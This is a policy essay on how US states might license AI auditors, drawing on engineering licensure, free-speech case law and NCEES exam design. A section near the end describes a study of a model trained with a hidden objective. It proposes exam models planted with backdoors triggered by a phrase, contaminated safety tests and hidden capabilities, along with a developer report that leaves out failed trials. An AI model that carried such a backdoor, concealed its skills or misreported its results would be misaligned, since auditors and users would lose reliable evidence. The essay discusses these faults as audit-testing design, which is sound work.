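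Oregon's definition of engineering practice covers any "professional service or creative work requiring engineering education, training and experience", and its examples include consultation, investigation, testimony, evaluation and design (Beckerman, 2018, quoting the definition in *Jarlstrom v. Aldridge*). North Carolina's similar definition covers the use of special mathematical and scientific knowledge in any service or creative work that takes an engineer's education and experience to do adequately (*Nutt v. Ritter*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, 2023). Doing such work in North Carolina without a licence is a misdemeanour.

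Under both definitions, a person who only evaluates other people's designs is practising engineering. A licensing law can therefore cover people who check work as well as those who produce it.

Both definitions are also circular, since they define engineering as work that requires an engineer's training. North Carolina's act does not define the word "engineering". Accredited degrees and national examinations limit the trouble this circularity causes, because they have settled roughly what an engineer's training is. A statute that reserved "work requiring the education, training and experience of an AI auditor" would lack that support, so a legislature would have to describe the task itself until there is an agreed training.

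### One licence, many disciplines

Although the PE examination is divided by discipline, most states issue a general licence to practise engineering. In those states, a person who passed in electrical power holds the same licence as a person who passed in geotechnical engineering. But California licenses civil, electrical and mechanical engineers separately, and Illinois has a separate licence for structural engineers. NCEES also keeps a separate "Model Law Structural Engineer" status for engineers who meet its structural standard.

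A general licence suits work that crosses disciplines. A water treatment plant has foundations, pumps and control circuits, and a law that assigned each to a different profession would cause disputes about where one profession's work ended and another's began. Engineers also learn new fields after their examinations. Wayne Nutt, the plaintiff in the North Carolina case, was a chemical engineer who became an expert in hydraulics by overseeing trenches that carried stormwater and chemical spills at his plant. A licence confined to chemical engineering would not have covered that expertise.

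An engineering licence does not limit its holder to one technical field, so an electrical engineer might take on the design of a bridge. States address this risk through a duty of competence in their rules of professional conduct, which typically require engineers to accept work only if education or experience has qualified them in the specific technical field. An engineer who seals a design outside the fields in which they are qualified can face discipline.

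The duty to practice only within one's competence relies on engineers to judge themselves honestly, and a board usually learns of a breach only after someone complains. It works fairly well because the people around an engineer can often see when the work doesn't match the engineer's expertise. A building official who receives bridge calculations from a specialist in electrical power has reason to ask questions, and so does the engineer's insurer. The same duty for AI auditors would require clients and officials who could tell one kind of AI expertise from another.

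### Three audits with little in common

An auditor of a tool that ranks job applicants needs to know employment law, how to obtain reliable data on applicants' race and sex, and how to compare selection rates. If the tool advances 40 per cent of white applicants and 28 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.7, which is below the four-fifths (0.8) that US employment regulators have long used as a warning level. Calculating this ratio is easier than deciding whether a gap in a small sample is due to chance, or using occupational psychology to judge whether the tool measures anything that predicts good work.

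An auditor of a model that looks for disease in medical scans needs clinical knowledge, and needs to know medical device law rather than employment law. Suppose the model flags 90 per cent of patients who have a disease and clears 90 per cent of those who don't. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, then among 10,000 patients the model flags 90 who are ill and 990 who are healthy, so only one flagged patient in twelve is ill. The auditor must know whether that is acceptable for this disease, how doctors will respond to the flags, whether the original diagnoses were right, and whether the results will hold at a hospital with different scanners.

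An auditor who has spent a career on hiring tools may never have done the work needed to test whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators need to know laboratory biology well enough to tell a dangerous answer from a merely plausible one. They also need skill at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, because a poor result may otherwise reflect weak prompting instead of a weak model. One common design measures how much further volunteers get on a task with the model than with only the internet. The evaluators have to choose tasks that are informative but not themselves hazardous, and keep the results secret.

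Even frontier testing requires several kinds of expertise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in June 2026 that a qualified third party test the largest models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813. A virologist who can assess the biological risks has no special insight into the cybersecurity risks.

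The three audits have only a few skills in common. Every auditor should be able to design a fair test, keep records, estimate uncertainty and report what the evidence does not cover. Courses in statistics and ethics would teach most of this, but someone who passed both could still be unable to do any of the three audits well.

### Three ways to draw the boundary

A state could copy engineering and issue one general licence, with a duty on each auditor to take only work they are competent to do. This would be the cheapest arrangement and the easiest to keep current, because the board would not have to redraw its categories whenever the technology changed. But the licence would certify only the small core of skills common to all auditors, who would have to judge for themselves whether they were competent to do more specialised work. A personal duty would at least improve on AB 1405, which leaves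 auditing firms to judge their own staff.

Separate licences by field would give clients more information and match the way people write AI standards. The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have required each published standard to identify the category, use case or type of AI system it applied to. But few engineers take even the computer engineering examination, and a licence in biological misuse testing might attract even fewer candidates. General-purpose models also cross field boundaries, since a company can use the same model to rank job applicants and summarise medical records. Field licences make most sense where a use already has its own regulator and a large number of audits, as medicine and hiring might.

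The remaining design reserves one legally defined task and leaves all other work open. Accountancy is similar. Anyone may keep a company's books or criticise its accounts, but a company that must file audited financial statements needs a licensed accountant's opinion on them. For AI, the reserved task might be certifying Illinois's annual compliance audit, or reviewing a frontier developer's risk report where a statute requires a review. The board could then examine candidates on that task. It would also know where to look for violations, because each reserved task would produce a document that someone had to file or publish.

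This design would miss a great deal, since an incompetent evaluator could still sell a hospital a worthless test that no statute required. It would also concentrate attention on whatever the legislature defined, and a compliance audit is easier to define than a search for unknown dangers. Even so, it looks like the best starting point because it needs the fewest licensees and the least agreement about what AI auditing is. It could include a duty of competence, requiring a licensee to bring in a biologist before certifying a claim about biology. American free speech law is another reason to prefer it.

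### What free speech law allows

Mats Järlström, who has a Swedish degree in electrical engineering and no American licence, became interested in traffic lights after his wife got a red-light-camera ticket in 2013. He spent three years analysing the standard formula for the length of a yellow light and found that it did not account for drivers who must slow down to turn. When he emailed Oregon's engineering board for help, it told him to stop calling himself an engineer. It later fined him $500, partly for sending his critique to members of the public.

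By the time of the judgment in December 2018, the board had refunded the fine and conceded that it had violated Järlström's free speech rights under the First Amendment. He also wanted the court to strike down the ban on unlicensed practice for everyone, but Beckerman refused. The other people he said the board had punished for their speech had worked for clients, one of them at the request of the Stop the Dump Coalition, a campaign group. She apparently thought a state could require a licence for such work. The board had by then limited its definition to work in "a commercial or professional context". NSPE has stressed that the 1919 licensing law survived.

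Beckerman struck the bare word "engineer" from Oregon's list of protected titles because, unlike "M.D." or "certified public accountant", it has no fixed meaning. "AI auditor" also has no fixed meaning, so a state would be legally safer protecting "licensed AI auditor". The law is not entirely clear, though. In one precedent she distinguished, an appeals court let Virginia keep a list of titles reserved for certified public accountants that included the plain word "auditor".

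In the North Carolina case, Nutt did have a client. In 2020, after he had retired, he agreed to be an expert witness for homeowners who blamed flooding during Hurricane Florence on a badly designed stormwater system. He calculated how much water a partly blocked pipe could carry and wrote a report with charts and tables. An opposing expert witness complained to the state's engineering board. The board found enough evidence that Nutt had practised without a licence and told him to stop producing such reports and giving engineering opinions, including in testimony.

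In court the board narrowed its position, saying it had no interest in punishing testimony and wanted a ruling only on the calculations, analysis and report behind it. That distinction matters for AI auditors, whose opinions also rest on technical work. In December 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina rejected the board's position. It held the licensing rules unconstitutional as applied to both unlicensed expert testimony and expert engineering reports, according to *NC ruling*, a summary by CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators. The court said some of Nutt's work might count as conduct, but "it ends up providing him the basis to speak his mind", as quoted in a Carolina Journal opinion piece, *North Carolina retiree strikes blow to new type of censorship*.

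The Institute for Justice, the libertarian law firm that represented Nutt, lists the complaint and this opinion on its case page, but no appeal. A higher court soon ruled in another dispute involving the same board, which had accused Michael Jones, who ran a drone company, of surveying land without a licence. In May 2024, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit unanimously sided with the board in *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Andrew Ritter* (2024). According to the Carolina Journal, the judges agreed that the surveying law regulated conduct and not speech, and that the state had a compelling interest in setting rules for surveyors.

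These rulings are hard to reconcile completely. Nutt won even though he, like the consultants in Oregon, worked on behalf of other people, and the view in Oregon was that the consultants probably would have lost. A plausible reading is that courts protect criticism and testimony more strongly than products that customers buy to rely on. If so, an AI evaluator who certifies a system for a paying developer would be closer to the surveyor, and a professor who publishes a critique of a chatbot would be closer to Järlström. Courts could rule either way on an evaluator whom a campaign group commissions to find fault with a model.

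The Supreme Court last ruled on professional speech on 31 March 2026. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, had challenged a state ban on therapy that tries to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, because it applied even to therapy that consisted only of talk. The Court held 8–1 that the lower courts had reviewed the ban too leniently. As applied to Chiles, the ban restricted speech according to viewpoint, so Colorado would have to satisfy strict scrutiny. Laws rarely pass this test, which requires them to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

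Colorado had compared its ban to traditional licensing of medicine. Gorsuch (2026), in *Chiles v. Salazar*, answered that licensing laws have traditionally addressed "what qualifications an individual must possess", and that a state's interest in qualifications does not entitle it to dictate a professional's point of view. An AI licensing law that required an examination would fit that tradition, but a law that forbade licensed auditors to conclude that a particular risk was negligible would be very hard to defend. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, added that a law based on the content of speech but neutral between viewpoints would raise a harder question. Rules about who may give an opinion on AI systems might well be laws of that kind.

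Gorsuch called the question in *Chiles* narrow, but others expect wider effects. *Occupational licensing has a First Amendment problem* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the ruling threatens licensing laws whose only real effect is to restrict what a professional may tell a willing adult client. The Institute for Justice goes further, saying that the First Amendment rules out licensing for every occupation that consists of speech. Reason's *Does the First Amendment protect the right to practice therapy* (2026) describes the institute's test case, in which Elizabeth Brokamp, a therapist, wants to treat clients by video in places where she has no licence. She lost in New York and won in the District of Columbia, where an appeal is pending. In November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Khatibi v. Yip*, a dispute about what California requires in doctors' continuing education courses.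 Three justices wanted to take the case, and the refusal does not decide the underlying question.

A broad ban on unlicensed AI auditing would invite a lawsuit with an uncertain result. Reserving a single task for licensed auditors would be much easier to defend. The state would only refuse to accept an unlicensed person's audit for one legal purpose, and that person could still test the same model, publish the findings and criticize the licensed auditor.

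### Academics, journalists and security researchers

People without credentials have found many of the best-known faults in automated systems. The Assembly committee gives two examples. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, rated Black people as more likely to reoffend than comparable white people. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and the company later confirmed it. If a statute defined AI auditing as broadly as Oregon defines engineering, to include "investigation" and "evaluation", the journalists and the Twitter users might have needed a licence.

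California avoids this by covering only people who conduct an audit on behalf of a third party. A newspaper that tests a model for its own story is not an auditor, and neither is a professor who tests one for a journal article. But university employees have no general exemption, and a laboratory that a city pays to check whether a hiring tool complies with state law could well be covered. The same distinction applies in engineering, where NCEES says that faculty members must have a licence if they practise engineering as state law defines it.

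Security researchers are the hardest case. Many look for flaws uninvited and then collect a reward, called a bug bounty, from the company whose product they broke into. It is unclear whether that company is then a client, or whether a report that a model's safeguards fail amounts to an audit. Researchers who work alone and irregularly are unlikely to spend years qualifying for a licence. If the law left them in doubt, some would keep quiet about what they found or sell it to someone else.

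Even an unsuccessful prosecution can do damage. North Carolina's engineering board threatened Nutt during the homeowners' lawsuit because his opponents' expert had complained. If a state made unlicensed AI auditing an offence, a developer facing an embarrassing report could likewise complain to the regulator. A sensible statute would exempt research, journalism and good-faith security testing by name, so that critics would not have to win a constitutional case first.

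### The industrial exemption

Nutt had worked legally as a chemical engineer without a licence from 1967 to 2013. North Carolina, like many other states, has an industrial exemption for engineers whose employers use their work internally or sell it as part of a product. The exemption allowed him to oversee drainage design at a chemical plant for decades, but the board objected when he told a court how much water a pipe would carry.

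The usual justification for the exemption is that licensing protects members of the public who hire an engineer and cannot judge the work, whereas a manufacturer can judge its own staff and has to pay if its products injure people. A manufacturer may also employ thousands of engineers, few of whom make final decisions. The Institute for Justice, which has an interest in making licences look unnecessary, says that by some estimates 80 per cent of American engineers legally work without one. NCEES wants every qualified person who practises engineering to seek a licence, "whether exempted by statute or regulation or not".

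An accident in Massachusetts tested the justification. On 13 September 2018, a contractor for the utility Columbia Gas was replacing old cast-iron gas mains in the Merrimack Valley with plastic ones. Pressure regulators kept the gas in the neighbourhood's pipes at low pressure, using readings from sensing lines attached to a main. The work plan did not include moving those lines from the old main to the new one. When the crew cut off the old main, its pressure fell, and the regulators opened fully as though the whole system were losing pressure. This sent high-pressure gas into people's homes. Explosions and fires killed one person, sent 22 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings.

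No professional engineer (PE) had reviewed or sealed the plan, because Massachusetts exempted public utilities' work from that requirement. The company's review had also left out the department that looked after the pressure regulators. In November 2018 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates pipeline accidents, recommended that Massachusetts end the exemption for utilities and require a PE's seal on their engineering drawings. It also recommended that the utility's parent company, NiSource, have its plans sealed. On 31 December, Massachusetts changed its law so that a PE must approve plans for gas work that could pose a material risk to public safety. The NTSB cannot compel states to act, but its final report in September 2019 urged 31 others to remove their exemptions for natural gas projects.

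The accident is good evidence that an employer's own interest is not enough to ensure safety, since Columbia Gas had every reason to avoid the explosions. It is weaker evidence that a licence would have prevented them. A PE who knew gas regulators would probably have asked about the sensing lines, but one with experience in another field might have sealed the plan without noticing the omission. The missing department might have caught the mistake without a licence. The NTSB's final report mainly blamed the company's weak engineering management, which failed to plan, review and oversee the work properly.

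### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers employ their own evaluators, who test models throughout training and supply much of the evidence in the companies' risk reports. California's phrase "on behalf of a third party" appears to exclude these evaluators, since they test models for their own employer. The result is similar to the industrial exemption in engineering licensure.

There are good arguments for keeping the exemption for in-house evaluators. They run tests constantly, often on models that the company will never release, and requiring a licence for this would slow down the work that finds problems early. Much of the work is research, for which nobody could write a sensible examination. Experienced evaluators are scarce, and requiring all of them to hold a licence might drive some from safety testing into parts of the company that need no licence. A developer that wants to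 know whether its model is dangerous can also judge an evaluator's skill at least as well as a state board could.

But a dangerous model is more like the gas main than a faulty machine inside a factory, because the people it could harm are mostly outside the company and never agreed to rely on its staff. Outside audits do not fully solve this problem, since an auditor who reviews a risk report depends heavily on tests that employees designed and ran. If those tests were poor, a licensed outsider might approve a well-written argument based on bad measurements. A full exemption would also give developers a reason to keep evaluation in-house, where they could hire whomever they liked.

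The change in Massachusetts suggests a compromise. The state required a licensed engineer to approve gas company plans that could endanger the public, but it did not require every employee who did engineering to get a licence. A state could likewise let anyone do internal AI testing but require a licensed person to approve the evaluation results a developer relies on when it tells the government that a frontier model is safe to release. That person might be an employee of the developer. The company would then need a few licensed evaluators rather than hundreds, and each would have to understand the tests well enough to know when to refuse approval.

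## The licensing examination

If a state required a licensed person to approve a developer's evaluation results, it would need a way to find out who could do the job. Engineering boards rely heavily on written examinations, partly because an employer's recommendation cannot get a weak candidate through one. Wendy Lick, who chaired the committee for the mechanical engineering examination, used to think that the PE examination was an extra hurdle for people who had already proved themselves. She changed her mind after volunteering to help revise it. She told Boykin (2016), in *The Ultimate Test*, that people with degrees and the required years of experience were getting questions wrong that they should have got right. Lick helps run the examination, so she is hardly neutral, but she makes a good point that a degree and a work history do not show what someone has failed to learn.

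### How NCEES makes an examination

NCEES starts developing an examination with a professional activities and knowledge study, in which people working in the discipline rate a long list of tasks, skills and areas of knowledge by relevance. The survey for the nuclear examination ran from March to June 2026 and took 20 to 40 minutes to complete, according to NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026). It was open to engineers with and without a licence and covered what a nuclear engineer with four to six years of experience needs to know to protect the public.

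Boykin reports that NCEES wants at least 200 survey responses, because fewer may give a false picture of the industry. That many would be hard to get in a field as small as AI auditing.

A committee of engineers then reviews the ratings with a psychometrician, a specialist in measuring knowledge and ability. They check whether engineers in different regions, or with different amounts of experience, gave different answers. The tasks and knowledge with the highest ratings become the specification, which sets what the examination covers. NCEES repeats this for each PE examination every six to eight years, and each revision takes 12 to 18 months. In March 2026, eight examinations were at some stage of a study, according to NCEES's *Minutes of the Participating Organizations Liaison Council* (2026).

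Volunteers write the questions. Under NCEES policy, each writer must hold an active licence, be an expert in the subject and know what a minimally qualified candidate can do. Nobody who works on an examination may teach a refresher course for it within the next three years. Both rules would be hard to apply to AI auditors. No one would yet hold a licence when the first examination was written, and the few people able to write good questions would probably also be in demand as teachers.

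New questions go into real examinations as unscored trial questions. The trial shows how many candidates answer correctly and whether the strongest candidates do better than the weakest. If the strongest do worse, the question is probably ambiguous or has the wrong answer marked as correct. According to NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), the NCEES committee that oversees the PE examinations concluded that trial questions do no harm as long as candidates have enough time. Candidates had less time per question on parts of the structural engineering examination than on other engineering examinations, and a larger share of the questions on those parts were trials. NCEES added an hour starting in April 2026.

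An examination also needs many more questions than any one candidate sees. For some examinations, a computer selects different questions for each candidate. NCEES requires the pool for these to have enough questions for three versions with no overlap, and wants enough in reserve for two more pools of similar make-up. With 80 scored questions per version, that comes to 720 questions, compared with 240 for an examination with one fixed version. The committee thought AI tools might speed up the first drafts of questions, but engineers would still have to check and trial them.

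### Setting the passing score

NCEES sets the passing score by asking a panel of engineers what a minimally competent candidate would score, not by passing a fixed share of candidates. *Volunteers needed*, NCEES's call for panellists to set the passing score for the 2024 structural engineering examination, describes a two-day meeting. The panel first agrees on a definition of minimum competence. Each panellist then takes the examination alone, rates the difficulty of every question and estimates how many first-time candidates should pass. Finally, the panel discusses the questions. NCEES usually repeats the process for each examination about every eight years.

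The Angoff method, named after the American psychometrician William Angoff, is based on rating questions one by one. Suppose a board for AI auditors has three judges rate a five-question test. Each judge imagines 100 barely competent auditors and estimates how many would answer each question correctly.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 90 | 80 | 85 | 85 |
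| Measurement | 70 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Evidence | 60 | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| Audit method | 80 | 70 | 75 | 75 |
| Ethics | 40 | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| Expected score out of 5 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

The averages add up to 0.85 + 0.70 + 0.55 + 0.75 + 0.35 = 3.2, which is the score the judges expect from a barely competent auditor. Scores are whole numbers, so the board has to set the passing score at 3 or 4. Rounding matters much less in a longer test. With 80 questions of the same average difficulty, the passing score would be 51.2 before rounding.

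Disagreement between judges matters more. On the 80-question test, Judge A alone would set the passing score at 54.4 and Judge B alone at 46.4, a gap of eight questions. Larger panels reduce the effect of one harsh or lenient judge, but they cannot help if the judges have different jobs in mind. A judge who thinks of an AI auditor as someone who checks documents will expect much less knowledge of statistics than one who has spent years testing models. The passing score therefore depends heavily on how the panel defines minimum competence, and there is no agreed definition of minimum competence for AI auditors.

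The passing score also has to be fair to candidates who get different versions. NCEES lowers the required score for a harder version and raises it for an easier one, an adjustment known as equating. A common method is to put some of the same questions in both versions. Suppose two groups of candidates both average 70 per cent on the shared questions, but the second group does four points worse on the rest. The groups seem equally able, so the second version is probably harder and its passing score should be lower.

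Pass rates can be surprisingly low even after a careful procedure. According to NCEES, in the year after the 2024 panels met, 13 per cent of 342 first-time candidates passed one structural engineering section on buildings, and 20 per cent of 241 passed another. Both were among the sections that later got the extra hour. Perhaps most of the candidates were unprepared, but judges who rate one question at a time may also underestimate the effect of running out of time. It is impossible to tell from a pass rate alone which explanation is right. A new board for AI auditors should expect to get its first passing score wrong and plan to review it early.

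### When a field is too small

NCEES adds a PE examination only if the discipline has an accredited degree programme and a national technical society agrees to support the examination. At least ten licensing boards must also each write to explain why they need it, with evidence that no existing examination covers the same knowledge and an estimate of how many people will take it. If the request passes review, NCEES carries out a practice study, and boards get a year's notice before the examination begins. A plumbing examination now in development will start in October 2028.

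AI auditing would struggle to meet the first requirement because it has no established degree of its own. It might find ten supportive boards, but boards that support an examination may not plan to use it. In 2026 an NCEES committee considered an examination for surveyors who specialise in geospatial data. The proposal had 11 letters of support and met the rules, so the committee recommended it. But the committee also warned the board of directors that 21 of the 25 jurisdictions that answered a follow-up request did not plan to use the examination for licensing.

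A committee reviews any existing examination that has too few first-time candidates for an accurate statistical analysis at two consecutive sittings. The committee can recommend keeping the examination, asking its supporters for a plan to attract candidates, putting it on probation or ending it. In 2026 the committee identified three examinations with low numbers and recommended no new action, but it proposed adding suspension to the options.

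NCEES expected to give more than 100,000 examinations in a year for the first time in 2025–26, according to the August issue of its *Licensure Exchange* (2026), but candidates are spread very unevenly across the different examinations. The table below uses NCEES's latest pass rates, which cover January to June 2026 for the three largest examinations listed and a single sitting in autumn 2025 for the others. The last column gives the standard error, or typical size of the chance error, in the estimated difficulty of a question that 60 per cent of candidates answer correctly.

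| PE examination | First-time candidates | Passed | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil: water resources and environmental | 2,620 | 71% | 1.0 |
| Electrical: power | 1,344 | 62% | 1.3 |
| Chemical | 225 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Agricultural and biological | 33 | 91% | 8.5 |
| Computer engineering | 27 | 56% | 9.4 |
| Nuclear | 21 | 48% | 10.7 |

The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of candidates who answer correctly and n is the number of candidates who see the question. With 1,000 candidates and p = 0.6, it is √(0.24/1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. With 16 candidates, the number who took NCEES's discontinued software engineering examination for the first time in one set of NCEES figures, it is √(0.24/16), or about 12 points. (The table assumes that every candidate sees the question. Where a computer gives each person a different selection,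 the errors are larger.)

An error of 12 points makes a trial nearly useless. A question's true difficulty could plausibly lie anywhere from 36 to 84 per cent, so the examiners could not tell an easy question from a hard one. They would also have trouble equating two versions of the examination, because that depends on comparing how different groups did on the same questions.

In 2024–25, 80 per cent of the 45 first-time candidates for the mining examination passed. NCEES introduced a new specification in October 2025, and the pass rate among the next 47 fell to 57 per cent. Chance alone would rarely cause a fall that large. But with so few candidates, it is hard to tell whether the test became harder or that year's candidates were weaker, which matters to anyone who narrowly failed.

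Small examinations also take a lot of money and experts' time. Twelve people attended the in-person meeting on the nuclear examination in 2024–25, when only 13 candidates took it for the first time. At the current fee of $400, the 26 people in the latest figures, including those retaking it, would pay $10,400. That would cover little of the cost of a survey, several meetings and a new set of questions. NCEES can spread its costs over tens of thousands of other candidates, but a separate board for AI auditors could not. This is another reason to begin with one examination on what all AI auditors should know.

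### What AI auditors could be tested on

Some of what an AI auditor needs to know will not go out of date. For example, a candidate might be asked how high a safeguard's true failure rate could be if it never failed in 200 independent trials. With 95 per cent confidence, the rate is below about 1.5 per cent (roughly 3 divided by 200). Answering "zero" is a serious mistake and will still be one in ten years. The question has one defensible answer, regardless of which company built the model.

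Measurement validity, or whether a test measures what people say it measures, is also lasting knowledge. A model may do well on a set of biology questions because the answers were in its training data. An examiner could describe such a case and ask which additional test would distinguish memorization from understanding. Knowing how to weigh evidence is lasting knowledge too. An auditor should know that a developer's summary is weaker evidence than the original records, and that finding no problem means little if the search was superficial.

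Audit method and ethics should be fairly stable too. Auditors will still need to define the question before they see the results, choose a sample, record what they did and report what they could not examine. They will also still have to decide what to do when a client offers more work or asks them to soften a finding. Multiple-choice questions are a weak test of ethics, though, because a dishonest candidate can still pick the right answer.

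Current test suites are a poor subject for a written examination because models become too capable for them and published questions end up in training data. Methods for eliciting capabilities change with each generation of models, so a prompt that got the best work out of last year's model may make no difference now. Facts about how particular models behave also date quickly. An examiner can safely ask what follows if a model acts differently when it recognises a test, but a question about which signs reveal this would soon be out of date.

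NCEES's timetable would make all this worse. A revision takes at least a year, boards then need notice, and the revised examination stays in use for six to eight years. *Notice of Future Changes to NCEES Exams and Supporting Materials* (Dekle, 2026) gave boards notice in July 2026 of changes due as late as autumn 2027. On that schedule, the last candidates to sit an examination would face questions based on a survey of practice from seven or more years earlier. David Whitman, a former NCEES president, told Boykin that industries have historically changed enough in six to eight years to need a new survey. Lick said that her discipline, mechanical engineering, does not change as rapidly as software engineering.

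An examination limited to lasting knowledge would resemble the FE examination more than the PE examination. It could keep out people who misread a confidence interval or do not recognise a conflict of interest. But a good statistician who had never tested a language model could pass it, so it would be a weak basis for letting someone certify a frontier model.

In 2026 an NCEES committee proposed letting engineers with a suitable doctorate skip the FE examination, because licensing boards learn little about them from a test of undergraduate fundamentals. The NCEES board of directors did not endorse the proposal. A licensing board for AI auditors would often face the same question, since many evaluators come from research. It should be slow to grant exemptions, because a doctorate in machine learning may not cover evidence or conflicts of interest.

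### The certificates that exist

AI auditors can already earn certificates. In 2025, ISACA launched its Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) certificate for people who already hold a recognised audit qualification, such as ISACA's Certified Information Systems Auditor. At launch, the examination had 90 multiple-choice questions on governance and risk, the operation of AI systems, and audit tools and techniques. The last topic made up only about a fifth of the examination.

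The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate, which requires no previous experience. Its multiple-choice examination covers the basics of AI, the laws and standards that apply to it, and how organisations should manage the AI systems they build or buy. The certificate is mainly for people who run AI governance inside organisations. ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit criteria for particular laws, trains people online and certifies them to audit against those criteria.

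Someone who checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework needs to know governance, documents and audit procedure, and the AAIA covers much of that. But a candidate can pass a multiple-choice examination without ever testing a model. The entry rule also fits badly with frontier evaluation, because it excludes an experienced METR evaluator with no audit qualification but admits an information systems auditor who has never run such an evaluation.

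Passing one of these examinations is evidence that a person knows the material, but not that they find more faults than other auditors do. Testing that would require giving auditors with and without the certification the same systems to audit, with faults known in advance. The AIGP and the AAIA date only from 2024 and 2025, and the number of people who hold them does not measure the quality of their work. California's registry will publish any relevant certifications that auditors list, so clients may start relying on these titles before anyone has compared the holders' work with that of other auditors.

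### When AI can pass the test

In 2023 Matthew Frenkel and Hebah Emara gave two versions of ChatGPT practice questions for the mechanical FE examination. GPT-4 answered 76 per cent correctly and the older GPT-3.5 answered 51 per cent. Frenkel and Emara thought neither was likely to pass the real examination, because neither could read diagrams. Current models are several generations newer and routinely read diagrams, so a board should assume that they can pass.

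The PE examination is not easy to cheat on, because candidates sit it at a test centre and may use only the reference handbook and design standards that NCEES provides on screen. Cheating is much easier when people can earn a certificate at home. A board for AI auditors would need test centres or very good supervision, and it would have to keep its questions out of AI models' training data.

Interpreting a pass is the harder problem. Boards treat a score as a sign of competence because an engineer who can solve 80 problems under time pressure has usually picked up other skills along the way, such as a sense of when an answer looks wrong. An AI model may solve the problems without those skills. A pass may also be weaker evidence of competence for people who study mainly with AI and learn to recognise types of question. AI evaluators face the same problem whenever a model does well on a benchmark.

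Auditors will also use AI in their work. Calculating an error rate by hand is still a useful skill, but noticing when an AI assistant has calculated one wrongly may matter more. Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, gives engineers similar advice in NCEES's newsletter: "supervise your intern, monitor your AI". An examination could test this skill by asking candidates to correct an AI-drafted audit report containing several errors. A short closed-book paper would still be worthwhile, because people who know no statistics are unlikely to catch statistical mistakes.

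### Portfolios and interviews

Engineers have begun to question how much weight a written examination should carry. In June 2026 Elizabeth Beckett, then NCEES's president, asked in the same newsletter how people would design licensing if they were starting today. She would probably keep examinations for their consistency and rigour, but not as the main measure of competence. Candidates might also present structured portfolios of their work, as engineers do in the United Kingdom, along with verified project experience, peer assessments and evidence of decisions made in difficult conditions. This was her own view, not NCEES policy. She named cybersecurity among the fields that do not always fit the current system.

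Portfolios have clear advantages for licensing AI auditors. A board could read a real audit report and ask the candidate who wrote it why they chose one test over another. It would not need hundreds of candidates to calibrate a question, and the material would always be recent. Interviews would also let examiners ask about matters on which experts disagree, because they could judge how well a candidate defends either position.

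The American Academy of Environmental Engineers and Scientists has similarly certified specialists for more than fifty years. Applicants must already hold an engineering licence, and the academy checks their experience and disciplinary record and gives them an advanced written or oral examination. Its report to NCEES compares this to medicine, where doctors share a basic licence and most also earn a certificate in a speciality. AI auditors could take one general examination and then qualify separately in specialities such as biological misuse or hiring tools.

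A board that judges candidates by a portfolio of AI audit reports may be unable to see their best work or tell who did it, because the reports are often confidential and usually written by several people. Peer assessment is also risky because so many people in the field know one another, and a candidate's assessor could easily be a former colleague or a competitor. A well-written report can also miss the most important fault in the system, and nobody reading the portfolio would know.

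### An audit with planted faults

A practical examination could avoid that last problem because the examiners would plant the faults themselves. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried the basic idea in 2025, when they trained a language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internals or its training data. This research exercise did not test individual competence, but it showed that people can plant a subtle fault and then check whether an auditor has found it.

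Examiners might prepare several small models for the licensing examination, each with a file of documents. One model could write insecure code only when a certain phrase appears in the request. Another could have been trained on the answers to its own safety test. A third could have a hidden skill that appears only after proper elicitation. One of the files could contain a developer's report that omits failed trials still recorded in the logs. Some of the systems should have no planted fault, or candidates would learn to report a problem every time.

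Each candidate would have perhaps two days, a fixed computing budget and whatever AI tools auditors normally use, and would then write a report and answer questions about it. Examiners would give credit for faults found and deduct it for false alarms. They would also check whether the evidence supported each finding and whether the candidate acknowledged what the tests could not rule out. A candidate who certified an untested claim should lose many marks, since that is the mistake a licence is meant to prevent.

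This design can work with few candidates, because the examiners know the right answers in advance, but it needs many faults. Suppose a weak auditor finds each fault 60 per cent of the time and a good one 80 per cent, and that each search is independent of the others. If the examination has five faults and candidates must find four, the weak auditor passes 34 per cent of the time and the good one only 74 per cent. With 20 faults and a passing score of 15, the weak auditor passes 13 per cent of the time and the good one 80 per cent. The longer examination is clearly better at separating the two, but the good auditor still fails one time in five, so candidates should be able to retake it promptly.

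Twenty good planted faults would be expensive to make, and the examiners would need new ones for each sitting because candidates would tell others what they had found. The faults are also limited to what the examiners can imagine, so a candidate might learn to find all the usual kinds and still miss a new danger. Written questions have the same limitation, and they never require a candidate to examine a model.

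A board could test this examination before any state requires a licence. It could ask people with the AAIA, experienced evaluators without it, and engineers who have never done an audit to find the same planted faults. If the certificate holders found no more faults than the engineers, a state would have little reason to accept the certificate as proof of competence. If the experienced evaluators did much better than both other groups, the board would have reason to require supervised practice as well as an examination.

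## The software engineering licence, 1998 to 2019

Engineering boards have already tried to license software engineers. Texas created a licence in 1998, and NCEES ran a national examination from 2013 to 2019, but very few people took it. The PE model has not been tried in any field closer to AI, though the comparison is inexact because software engineers build systems and AI auditors assess them.

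### Texas creates a licence

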